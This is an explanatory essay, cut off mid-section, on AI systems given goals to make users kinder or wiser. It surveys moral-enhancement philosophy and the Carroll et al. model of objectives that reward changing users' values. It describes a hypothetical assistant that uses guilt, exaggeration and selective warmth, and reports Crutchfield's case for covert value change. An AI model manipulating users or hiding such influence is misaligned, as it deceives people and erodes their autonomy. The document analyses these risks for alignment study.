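# Giving AI systems the goal of improving human values, and how it can lead to manipulation

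## What it means to give an AI system the goal of improving people

A value-improvement goal is an objective that directs an AI system to improve people's values or character, for example by making them kinder, wiser or more cooperative. An objective is the quantity that developers train or instruct a system to maximize. Usually that quantity measures performance on a task, such as how many test questions the system answers correctly. In a value-improvement goal, it depends on changes in the people who use the system. There are many ways to change a person, including manipulation, and a goal that specifies only the desired change permits all of them.

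Suppose a company runs a chat assistant with many millions of users and adds one instruction: make users kinder. The company does not specify how. The assistant talks with people about their jobs, their marriages and their neighbours, so it has plenty of openings. It could:

- answer a question about how much of one's income to give away, with figures and with arguments on several sides
- point out, before a user sends an angry message, how the recipient may read it
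- offer a gentler wording that the user can take or leave
- bring up a true and moving story about a stranger's hardship at the moment when a user is deciding whether to donate
- praise every generous remark warmly and turn cool after a selfish one
- overstate the hurt that a sharp reply caused
- make a user who won't lend money to a brother feel guilty about it, night after night, until the user gives in

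Any of these might work, and the instruction doesn't rank them. The later items closely resemble a list in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In its example, Irving has failed to give Tonya reasons for doing what he wants, so he tries other tactics: he exaggerates, nags, makes her feel guilty, and threatens to withdraw his friendship. The entry doesn't specify what Irving wants Tonya to do, so it could be something kind.

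The assistant is invented, but milder systems exist. In 2019 the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor introduced Kindness Reminder, a feature that detects potentially hurtful replies and asks members to reconsider before posting them. In early US tests, Nextdoor (2019) reported, one in five people who saw the message edited their comment, which cut negative comments by 20%. Four years later Nextdoor (2023) began testing generative AI that suggests kinder rewordings, and described its purpose as cultivating "a kinder world". Both methods are gentle and visible to members. However, the figures measure changes in comments, so they don't show whether the people writing them became kinder. Nextdoor found that the reminder appeared less often over time in the test areas, which may mean that members had become more considerate, or that they had learned which phrases triggered it. A company that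 wanted to make people kinder would have to measure something closer to character than their comments.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at TU Delft who spoke to the Dutch Rathenau Instituut for *AI and manipulation*, thinks AI may increase the amount of manipulation in people's lives because it can target individuals and reach far more people. He sees no moral difference in kind between manipulation by AI and older forms of manipulation.

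### The basic terms

Several words in this debate have everyday meanings that are looser than the argument needs.

Values are what a person holds important across situations. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2023) gives the example of honesty, which can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns one particular thing. People also rank their values by importance, and according to Schwartz, the trade-offs between values guide action. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and benevolence at the expense of pleasure and stimulation. So if a user starts giving more weight to helping others, they give less to something else, such as ambition, comfort or independence.

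The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a comparison, in which someone prefers one thing to another. A user who would rather spend Saturday at home than at a food bank has a preference, but may still value generosity highly and just be tired. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls meta-preferences. Its example is a person with racist instincts who wishes not to have them. The paper adds that people care how their preferences form. Someone might want to become more patient through practice rather than fear.

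Value change is a shift in what a person considers important, or in how they rank those things. For example, a new parent might start to put safety above adventure. Some measured shifts are less lasting. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that people who had used a language model as a thinking partner reported different value priorities immediately afterwards, but that the effect had faded by the next task.

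Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving accurate reasons that the person can inspect and reject. For example, an assistant might show a user that a charity wastes less money than the user had believed, and the user might then decide to give. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language models can disempower their users, makes a similar distinction. It does not count a user's value judgement as distorted if the user reflects on the system's view, adopts it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values, or if the user's values change after the system corrects a factual mistake.

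Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they dispute its exact definition. Making the user feel guilty every night about the brother's loan is a clear case. The case would be less clear if the user had stolen from the brother and shrugged it off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty about what they prefer may not be manipulative if that preference is seriously immoral.

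Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and revise their values, and to act on them, through their own reflection. A user who reads the case for giving away a tenth of their income exercises as much autonomy by rejecting it as by accepting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy from freedom. Freedom concerns whether people can do what they want, while autonomy concerns whether their wants are their own. An assistant that trained its users to feel shame at every refusal would leave them free in this sense, since it would block none of their choices, but it would still reduce their autonomy.

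Paternalism is interference with a person, without consent, for that person's own good. A doctor who hides a grim diagnosis to spare the patient acts paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* uses the term "moral paternalism" when the good is the person's moral character. An assistant that secretly tries to improve its users' characters for their own sake would fit that description. If it did the same thing for the sake of the users' neighbours, it would not be paternalistic, because the aim would no longer be the users' own good, but the users still would not have consented.

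Finally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as permission for a particular act as it was described to the person, who must understand what is proposed, choose voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. A patient who agrees to be examined for cancer has not agreed to an experiment, even if the same doctor does both. Likewise, a person who signs up for help with emails has not agreed to let the assistant use the drafts to try to improve their character.

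### An outcome, a service or a limit

"Make users kinder" can mean at least three things: bring about an outcome in which people are kinder, help people become kinder when they ask for that help, or avoid making people crueller while doing other work. People switch between these meanings in conversation without noticing, but an AI system will soon behave differently depending on which one it is given.

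A user called Dana, who is blunt and content to be so, asks an AI assistant for help with a critical review of a colleague's report. If the assistant treats kindness as a service, it only helps with the review, because Dana has not asked to change. If it treats kindness as a limit, it helps write a blunt review but avoids encouraging Dana to humiliate the colleague. If it treats kindness as an outcome, Dana's bluntness is a shortfall. A score that adds up the kindness of all users includes Dana's kindness but not whether Dana consented to change. The assistant may even put more effort into changing Dana than into changing someone who is already gentle, because Dana has more room for improvement.

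So only the outcome goal makes a person's values a target whether or not the person agrees. It also goes further than most of the "nudges" that Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler have defended, such as placing the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria, because it applies even to people who do not hold the end being promoted. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a nudge steers people towards ends they already hold.

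Some versions of the service goal are still unsafe. A user who asks for help becoming more patient has agreed to that aim but not to every means of reaching it, and certainly not to being lied to. The system may also have influenced the request itself. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system's own operation forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people rather than serving them. If the assistant had spent a year hinting to Dana that blunt people die lonely, Dana's eventual request for coaching would be poor evidence that Dana wanted it.

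AI developers already use limits, such as Anthropic's "hard constraints", which are behaviours its Claude models should never engage in. A limit on cruelty needs careful wording. "Do not make people crueller" restricts what the assistant does, but "Do not let people become crueller" is an outcome goal again, because it obliges the assistant to counteract every other influence on the user, such as a bad boss or a bitter divorce. Too broad a limit could also keep people's values from changing. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract that treats human values as changeable, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. For example, a user who decides to stop giving money to an exploitative relative may seem less kind to the assistant, but may have thought the decision through carefully.

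### Kind to whom, and wise in whose eyes

Even a developer with the best intentions has to decide what the words mean, and the decision is a moral one.

Schwartz sorts human values into ten basic types, and kindness falls under two of them. Benevolence is concern for the welfare of people one is often in contact with, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. Suppose someone has 500 euros to spare and can either cover a cousin's overdue rent or pay for medicine for strangers abroad. The cousin comes first if kindness means benevolence, but if it means universalism, the money probably does more abroad and preferring the cousin starts to look like favouritism. An assistant that scores kindness by only one of these values will push people away from acting on the other, and with many millions of users it will push all of them in the same direction.

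Wisdom is no easier to define. Schwartz's classification of values lists it under universalism, with broadmindedness and social justice, which associates it with reform. Many people would place it closer to tradition, the value of accepting the customs of one's culture or religion, because they think a wise person hesitates before discarding an old arrangement. An assistant's idea of wisdom will show in its answers when users ask whether to leave a strict religious community or how to vote on a new constitution.

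Giving an AI system the goal of making people more cooperative involves choosing which schemes they should cooperate in. Suppose a manager asks staff to keep quiet about unpaid overtime. Staff who comply are cooperative in an ordinary sense, close to what Schwartz calls conformity: they restrain actions that might upset others or violate expectations. Staff who organise a joint complaint also cooperate, with one another and against the manager's scheme. Companies that fix prices together cooperate too. All three would equally serve a goal of more cooperation that didn't include a view about which schemes are just.

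*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a related weakness in systems that take their values from free text. When people contribute a slogan such as "Family Values", they may be expressing loyalty to a political camp or a complex position on child welfare, and the system cannot tell which. Whoever controls the framing can then decide what the slogan means. The word "kind" is at least as vulnerable to this. Almost nobody objects to kindness, so the choice of what counts as kind gets little scrutiny, and the person who writes the scoring guide makes it for everyone. Tjerk Timan, a policy analyst who spoke to the Rathenau Instituut, makes much the same complaint about content filtering on social media, which Timan thinks spreads American values in a subtle and hidden way.

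The problem is worst for the outcome goal, because the system may pursue it when no user has asked, using the developer's interpretation of a word like "kinder". A user who asks for help becoming kinder can explain what they mean and object when the assistant gets it wrong.

### The steps from goal to manipulation

A well-meant outcome goal could lead to manipulation in five steps. Each step is open to dispute, and if any of them fails, the goal would not lead to manipulation in this way.

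1. Someone makes a case for improvement. Cruel and short-sighted people do great harm, and advocates of moral enhancement, meaning the use of technology to improve people's moral motives, judgement or conduct, see a remedy in better people. A developer adopts the aim as an outcome.
2. The developer turns the aim into an objective with a score. Whatever raises the score counts as success, so guilt that works counts for as much as an argument that works.
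3. The system has means of persuasion that are effective on real people, and it can fit them to each user.
4. The conversations change what users hold important, and not just what they write to the assistant that day.
5. The users approve of the change, because they now judge it by their new values. The developer takes their approval as proof that the change was an improvement, and carries on.

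## The case for improving people's morals, and how it came to include covert means

The best-known argument for using technology to make people morally better concerns human survival. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu first published it in 2008, with drugs and genetic interventions in mind, and Savulescu later helped apply the idea to AI.

### Persson and Savulescu's argument

For nearly all of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone else, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, hypothesise that human moral psychology still suits those conditions. People have a sense of justice but apply it mostly to their own group. A few states can now destroy the world with nuclear weapons, and Persson and Savulescu expect that this century perhaps millions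 of people will gain similar power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. They call the worst outcome "ultimate harm", which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. Even if only a tiny fraction of people would want to cause it, a population of billions will include some of them.

Persson and Savulescu don't expect good people to stop the bad ones every time, because they think it is much easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most drivers could kill several people today by ploughing into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save that many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if anyone removes a single card. The bioethicist John Harris disagrees. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a bomber in 2009 on a plane carrying 290 people. Persson and Savulescu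 answer that Schuringa could save those lives only because someone within his reach had just endangered them. That seems right, and it matters for the argument because an attacker can do the harm if rescuers fail even once.

Moral education is the obvious remedy, and Persson and Savulescu favour it, but they doubt that it is enough. Being good requires a motive strong enough to overpower selfishness, nepotism and xenophobia as well as knowledge of what is right. They suspect that this is why morals have improved so little since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, compared with technology. They would therefore strengthen altruism and the sense of justice directly. Both have a biological basis, they argue, citing studies of twins and evidence that women on average have more empathy than men. (An average difference between the sexes could also come from upbringing, so the second point is weak support.)

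They admit that biological techniques are a long way off, and they would happily accept cognitive means if those worked. They say the matter is so urgent that humanity should seek "*whatever* means there are". In context, they are calling for research into biology alongside education. Still, like the instruction "make users kinder", the phrase doesn't specify which means to use.

### The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

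Harris's deeper objection is that an intervention that makes wrongdoing impossible also removes virtue. An act is virtuous only if the person chose it, he argues, and nobody can choose the good without being free to choose otherwise. He takes this idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris does support improving morals through wide reading, general cognitive enhancement, and teaching children to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct, because prejudice usually involves false beliefs that people can correct.

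Savulescu and Persson invented the God Machine to test how much this freedom is worth. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it as a computer that monitors every person's mental states and can change them within nanoseconds, unnoticed. It acts only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grossly immoral act such as murder, torture or rape. It then makes the person change their mind or forget about the act. The machine doesn't prevent petty theft or tax evasion, so people can still do wrong and learn from it.

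Most people would never trigger the machine, and Persson and Savulescu argue that these people lose nothing important. They adapt an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly by yourself and it stays idle. You seem to deserve as much praise as anyone else. Harris compares your position to sitting in a room that you don't know is locked, where you aren't free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you aren't, but reply that if you want to stay, you stay freely. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* raises the further difficulty that people living under the machine seem unable to tell whether they, or anyone else, deserve praise for not committing murder.

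The locked room example also doesn't cover would-be murderers, whose minds the machine does change. For them, Persson and Savulescu argue that the freedom to murder is worth far less than the victim's life. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, thinks that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall should outweigh the value of people behaving morally. It is hard to see how they could explain this in the case of murder.

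Persson and Savulescu hold that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse, so their machine ignores petty theft. By that standard, an assistant would not be justified in secretly softening Dana, the blunt user who never asked to change, because it would prevent only everyday unkindness, in this case a harsh review.

Harris also asked who would regulate such a machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest regular review by a democratically elected assembly, with some acts permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed. If members were about to vote to reclassify one of these acts, the machine would interfere with their decision. They defend this by pointing out that German democracy brought Hitler to power. But it would also prevent the assembly from correcting a mistake in the permanent lists. *Better living through chemistry*,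 a reply to the original God Machine paper, argues that any biomedical technology for shaping people's dispositions is much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

Persson and Savulescu don't expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever. They also don't count its interventions as moral enhancement, because blocking an act doesn't improve anyone's motives. The enhancement they want would make people respond with more sympathy when they have reason to. This brings their view closer to that of Harris (2016), who asks in *Moral Blindness* whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good could be an enhancement.

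### From desirable to compulsory to covert

The philosopher Parker Crutchfield took the argument to its most extreme conclusion. If moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, argues Crutchfield (2019), in *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, then governments or whoever else runs the programme ought to keep it secret from the people receiving it. Laid out in full, the chain has six premises:

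1. Ultimate harm would be so bad that preventing it is worth any cost.
2. Moral enhancement is necessary to prevent it, because no set of other measures would suffice.
3. The enhancement is safe and effective. Together with premises 1 and 2, this makes enhancement desirable.
4. The people most likely to cause ultimate harm are the least likely to volunteer. So enhancement should be compulsory, and for everyone.
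5. A compulsory programme protects the whole population, so it falls under the ethics of public health, which permits more interference with individuals than ordinary medicine does.
6. By the standards of public health ethics, a secret programme is better than an open one. So enhancement should be covert.

Crutchfield openly assumes premises 2 and 3, and concedes that no existing technique is safe and effective enough. A critic can reject either premise. Harris thinks that cognitive enhancement and education can improve people's morals, which would make biological enhancement unnecessary. On safety, Fabiano (2018) warns in *Probing the risks of moral enhancement* that a drug that made individuals more cooperative could make them more loyal to their own group and so increase conflict between groups. The change could also be hard to reverse, because people with altered motives might want to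 alter themselves further. Fabiano still supports moral enhancement, as long as a theory of the virtues guides it.

Premise 4 is the reason for making moral enhancement compulsory rather than voluntary. According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, Persson and Savulescu relied on it in 2008 to argue for compulsory enhancement for everyone, but they moved away from that position in later work. The premise is plausible, since terrorists are unlikely to volunteer for moral enhancement. However, it shows only that a voluntary programme would miss the most dangerous people. Premises 2 and 3 are also needed to show that a compulsory programme would reach them and work. The philosopher Vojin Rakić, who defends voluntary enhancement, denies that some methods would work under compulsion. As Crutchfield reports, Rakić argues that the hormone oxytocin improves people morally only if they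 also reflect, and that compulsion undermines reflection.

Premise 5 changes the standard by which enhancement is judged. Crutchfield compares enhancement with quarantine, fluoridated water and compulsory vaccination, all of which restrict some people's liberty to protect everyone. In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, Alexander Zambrano doubts that enhancement belongs in this group. The comparison supports secrecy less well than compulsion, because people in quarantine know they are there. Crutchfield admits that examples of secret public health programmes are hard to give, because any programme he had heard of would not be very secret.

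Most of the work of getting from "compulsory" to "covert" happens in premise 6. Crutchfield asks the reader to imagine that doctors enhance children at their routine vaccinations. In the open version, the enhancement goes on the child's health record. In the secret version, neither the children nor their parents ever hear of it, and only a handful of people know. Crutchfield then compares the two on the values that public health ethics recognises:

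- **Utility.** Nobody can refuse a treatment they don't know about, so fewer people slip through. People who would have objected are also spared the distress of knowing.
- **Liberty.** An open programme needs fines, exclusion or prison for those who refuse. A secret one needs none of these.
- **Equality and fairness.** The rich can't pay their way out, and doctors who disapprove can't quietly skip their patients.
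- **Transparency, solidarity and trust.** The open programme wins on transparency and solidarity, and probably on trust.

Crutchfield prefers the first three entries to the last. He offers no criteria for ranking them, but argues that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees. But transparency also lets people find out when a programme is harming them. Crutchfield counts public protest as a gain in solidarity for the open programme, but misses its more important use, stopping a mistake. If the enhancement made people docile rather than kind, patients in a secret programme would have no way to connect the change with its cause.

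Crutchfield even argues that secrecy protects autonomy. In his view, autonomous people embrace their values as their own, which is harder for someone who knows that a programme installed them. Those who don't know face fewer obstacles to seeing the values as their own, "such as the knowledge that they are not". This argument treats being unaware of an influence as equivalent to accepting it. It implies that the better hidden an influence is, the better it respects the person. Zambrano argues that autonomy favours an open programme. Crutchfield defended his view again in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

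Crutchfield argues only that if enhancement is compulsory, it ought to be secret. He doesn't try to show that it should be compulsory, and he points out that readers who find secret enhancement unacceptable can use his argument to conclude that enhancement ought not to be compulsory.

The threat in premise 1 justifies the rest of the argument, and it is absent here because nobody's survival depends on whether a chat assistant's users become kinder. But developers planning a product could still reason much as premises 4 and 6 do. The users with the most room to become kinder are the least likely to ask for help, so a developer who wants results will let the assistant act unasked. Users who know the assistant is working on their character may resist, so the results improve if nobody tells them. Each decision looks sensible to a developer who asks only how many people end up kinder.

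### Moral advisers that use AI

Several philosophers have proposed AI as a gentler alternative to drugs and genetic modification, and the most prominent designs let users choose their own values. In 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would monitor conditions affecting a user's judgement, such as lack of sleep, prompt the user to notice moral problems, and give advice. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) quotes their method, in which the user gives each value on a list a weight between 0 and 1. The system rates each possible action from −1 to 1 on how far it upholds each value, then adjusts the rating by that value's weight.

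Suppose a user gives helping others a weight of 1 and obeying the law a weight of 0.5, and wonders whether to break the speed limit to get an injured stranger to hospital. Speeding rates 1 for helping and −1 for legality. If the system adds up the weighted ratings, speeding scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Waiting for an ambulance might rate −0.5 for helping and 1 for legality, for a score of −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. The system therefore recommends speeding. If the weights were swapped, it would recommend waiting.

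Klincewicz objects that such a system leaves bad values unchanged. In his example, a racist named John sees a police officer abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John may sincerely give fairness the maximum weight and still think that it doesn't apply to Chinese people, so the advice won't persuade him. Klincewicz would instead build a system that gives John arguments from established moral theories, such as Kant's or utilitarianism. He suggests that because people sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, designers can exploit that trust to persuade people who would dismiss the same argument from a human.

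Klincewicz insists that this is rational persuasion, since John hears reasons and remains free to reject them, and adds that John would first have to choose to use the system. The reasons may well be good, but if John accepts them because he overestimates the machine, he is persuaded partly by undue trust, which would make a bad argument more persuasive too. Klincewicz faces the same difficulty as premise 4, that the people who most need to change are the least willing, and his solution also weakens their ability to resist.

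A later chapter, *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022), has a more modest aim. It considers only people who want to improve, and judges improvement by their own values. In its example, Flora is in a restaurant and can't decide between roast beef, factory-farmed chicken, salmon and a vegan dish. An assistant could tell her whether fish feel pain, or give her the best arguments for and against vegetarianism. If instead her grandmother has lovingly cooked a chicken, it could remind her that she has regretted ignoring a cook's feelings before. The chapter also names some risks that remain even when the user is in charge: the assistant needs sensitive data about the user's morals, outsiders inevitably influence its design, and the user may adopt its conclusions without adequate reasons.

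Francisco Lara, a philosopher at the University of Granada, gives that last risk the most weight. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that users who enter their values once and then receive verdicts don't learn to reason, and would decide as they did before if they lost the adviser. Lara proposes an assistant called SocrAI that mainly asks questions. The user suggests an answer to a moral problem, and SocrAI tests it for factual errors, vague concepts and faulty logic. Lara adds three safeguards: the assistant aims to teach rather than change behaviour directly, the user takes a full part in the reasoning, and the designers build in no substantive moral view. He also limits the empathy it teaches to imagining what other people think and feel, so it doesn't tell users to care. Total neutrality seems unlikely because someone must still choose which questions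 the assistant asks, but users can inspect a question more easily than a hidden score.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, reach a similar conclusion from the way people learn. An AI adviser can tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, or ask why someone might choose it over the steak. Users who just obey may act well, but they don't understand why the advice is right, so they can't apply it to a new case, and their moral skills may fade from lack of practice. Landes and colleagues therefore want advisers that inspire users to think for themselves. They admit that such an adviser is hard to design, because users must take it seriously enough to think about what it tells them, but not so seriously that they just do it.

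### Three designs for the kindness assistant

*AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) sorts these proposals by how much of the moral decision they leave to the user. "Substitutive" systems decide for the user, "value-driven" systems apply values the user has chosen, and "value-open" systems help the user examine those values.

| Type | What the kindness assistant does | Berber's assessment |
|---|---|---|
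| Substitutive | Decides what a kind review would contain and gives Dana the text to send | Fast and effective if the system judges better than people do, but it undermines Dana's self-direction and moral skills |
| Value-driven | Asks Dana to rank honesty, kindness and other values, then recommends a review that fits the ranking, which may be a blunt one | Respects autonomy, but makes Dana morally better only if Dana's values are good |
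| Value-open | Asks what the review is for and how the colleague could use it, then lets Dana decide | Respects autonomy and builds skills, but may be slow, inconclusive and easy to give up |

Some proposals combine these approaches. In 2018, Savulescu and Alberto Giubilini suggested that moral experts could program basic limits into a value-driven adviser so that nobody could use it for immoral ends. Berber thinks forbidding certain values in advance would infringe users' autonomy. In 2023, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels proposed a value-open system with several AI mentors from different traditions, such as Stoicism and Confucianism, who would debate with the user and perhaps with one another. Such a system would at least show Dana that the traditions disagree about kindness, though Berber worries that so many viewpoints could leave users unable to decide anything.

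Berber knew of no tool built specifically for moral enhancement, so the assessments in the table are predictions that experiments could overturn. They all suggest a trade-off between how fast a system changes behaviour and how much control it leaves people. Berber recommends developing a variety of tools for different needs.

The value-open design comes closest to respecting Dana, who may finish the conversation as blunt as before but with better reasons. It is also close to ordinary moral education, whose slowness led Persson and Savulescu to look for something stronger. Lara concedes that it will appeal only to people who already want to examine their lives. The design would probably score badly if a company judged its assistant by how much kinder its users became.

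## Why an objective that scores people's values rewards manipulation

A company that judges its assistant by how much kinder users become treats their values as something the assistant can change. The usual mathematics of AI training instead assumes that what people want stays fixed while the system works out how to provide it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and examines what various objectives then reward. Its model defines precisely what it means for an objective to reward changing people, and a small extension covers the goal of making them kinder.

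### A model in which people change

A Markov decision process is a standard way to describe decisions made in steps. At each step, the world is in a state s, an AI system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns the step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected total reward over a certain number of steps, called the horizon. For a chat assistant, the state could be the conversation so far, the action a reply, and the reward the user's rating.

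Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ (theta) for the person's "cognitive state". It covers anything that affects how the person judges the system's actions, including values, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same reply can receive a high reward under one θ and a low reward under another. The system's actions can change θ as well as s. Carroll and colleagues call this a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

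Once θ can change, "the highest total reward" has no single meaning, because the total depends on which θ is used to calculate it. Blunt Dana and a gentler future Dana may disagree about which edits to a review were good. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could come to have, the situation is "normatively ambiguous", and the developer has to decide whose judgement counts.

The model also needs a definition of influence, which means comparing what happens with something. Carroll and colleagues compare it with an inaction baseline, the way θ would have developed if the system had done nothing. A policy π influences the person if

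P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction),

that is, if it changes the probabilities of the different courses that the person's cognitive state could take. An objective creates an influence incentive if *every* policy that maximizes it influences the person.

This definition is deliberately broad. It includes unintended side effects of training, and it includes preventing a change. If Dana would have mellowed with age, an assistant that kept Dana blunt would count as an influence. The definition is also morally neutral, since a good teacher influences people too. Its main practical weakness is that no company can observe the baseline, which is what a user's values would have become without its product. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers should be especially careful about influence where the baseline is especially hard to determine.

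### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example has one person, Bob, and two possible actions. The system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluations depend on which state he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
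| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the objective scores each step by Bob's values at the time. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because natural Bob hates it. Each later one scores 100, because by then Bob likes them. Over n steps, showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing scores 10n. With two steps, doing nothing is better, scoring 20 against 0. With three, showing the theories is better, scoring 100 against 30, and with ten it scores 800 against 100. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he was strongly opposed to that at the start.

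A defender of this way of counting can reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off, since he gets much more of what he now values. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum makes sense only if a point from natural Bob is worth the same as a point from influenced Bob, and that philosophers dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves. Natural Bob also can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. If he changed his score from −100 to −10,000, influencing him would no longer produce the higher total over ten steps, but influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

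In another of their examples, the person prefers to be left alone whether or not they have been influenced. The uninfluenced person gives 5 points for inaction and 0 for influence, and the influenced person gives 25 and 20. Leaving the person alone for ten steps earns 50 points. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185. Influence earns a higher total even though its only effect is to make the person give higher scores.

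The paper then uses Bob's numbers for a more sympathetic case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she is energized, she wants the trainer to always nudge her, even when she is tired and would object. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would still want the other system to leave Bob alone. The two cases are mathematically identical, though, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give the same answer for both. A developer who wants to make users kinder will probably think they are all like Diana, and couldn't tell from the reward figures if some were like Bob.

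### When influence pays in general

Theorem 1 in the same paper extends the reasoning beyond Bob. It concerns a simplified world with finitely many states and actions, no chance events, and two cognitive states: the initial one, θ₀, and an influenced one, θ₁. The person moves from θ₀ to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular action, and can never move back. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ, when the person judges each step at the time. Let s₀ be the initial state and s₁ the state just after the influence. If there is a policy π for which

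r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then the objective creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon.

If the influenced person would on average give even slightly higher scores than the uninfluenced person ever could, then influencing them eventually gives the system a higher total score. The proof relies on the system losing score once to influence the person but gaining the difference at every later step. Over h steps the gain eventually exceeds ε × h, which outgrows any fixed loss. Bob doesn't quite fit the theorem because he can revert. If he couldn't, his average score would be 100 with influence and 10 without it, and the condition would easily hold.

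The theorem describes the best policies in a very simple world, and doesn't show whether real training would find them. Still, its condition is easy to meet. It requires only that the system could change the person into someone easier to please, whether or not anyone wanted it to have that influence.

### Changing the judge, or the horizon

Letting Bob judge each step at the time is only one option. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, four of which choose the judge in a fairly simple way. (The others mostly try to limit influence, often at the price of recommending inaction.)

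| Objective | Who judges each step | Best policy for Bob | A similar existing method or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Show conspiracy theories, if there are at least three steps | Recommender systems trained on clicks |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show them, even if there is only one step | Language models trained on people's comparisons of finished replies |
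| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Do nothing, unless he started as a conspiracy theorist | Learning a person's preferences once, then optimizing for them |
| Privileged reward | The version of Bob that the developer considers correct | Depends on the developer's choice | Serving the preferences people would have if they knew more |

Final reward is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores every earlier objection, so natural Bob's −100 no longer counts and influencing him is immediately worthwhile. Initial reward protects natural Bob, but it also preserves whatever state a person was in when the developer measured their preferences. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun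 to question them. Initial reward can even push people away from their starting values. In another example, Derek wants to be a poet, and his assistant makes him one, but he ends up hating the life.

Privileged reward works well if the developer picks the right judge, but picking the judge means answering the moral question that the developer hoped to settle with mathematics.

Shortening the horizon limits some kinds of manipulation but can encourage others. A system trained over two steps can't learn any influence that takes five, and it has less time to make up for any reward it loses at first. But it also doesn't account for harm that influence does later. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more reward than real news at first but leaves the user disillusioned, so later rewards fall. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks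 further ahead chooses news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Guilt may work in a similar way, producing a quick concession and then resentment. If so, a company that shortened the horizon to prevent slow pressure on users' characters would end up favouring guilt.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. A developer might choose each reply separately, but always pick the one with the highest predicted kindness score a month later, and keep retraining the predictor on new data. This looks like a one-step system, but Carroll and colleagues show that with accurate enough predictions, such retraining arrives at the same policy as explicit planning for the long-term score. In 2016 YouTube similarly recommended videos one at a time while taking the whole session's viewing time into account.

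### When kindness itself is the score

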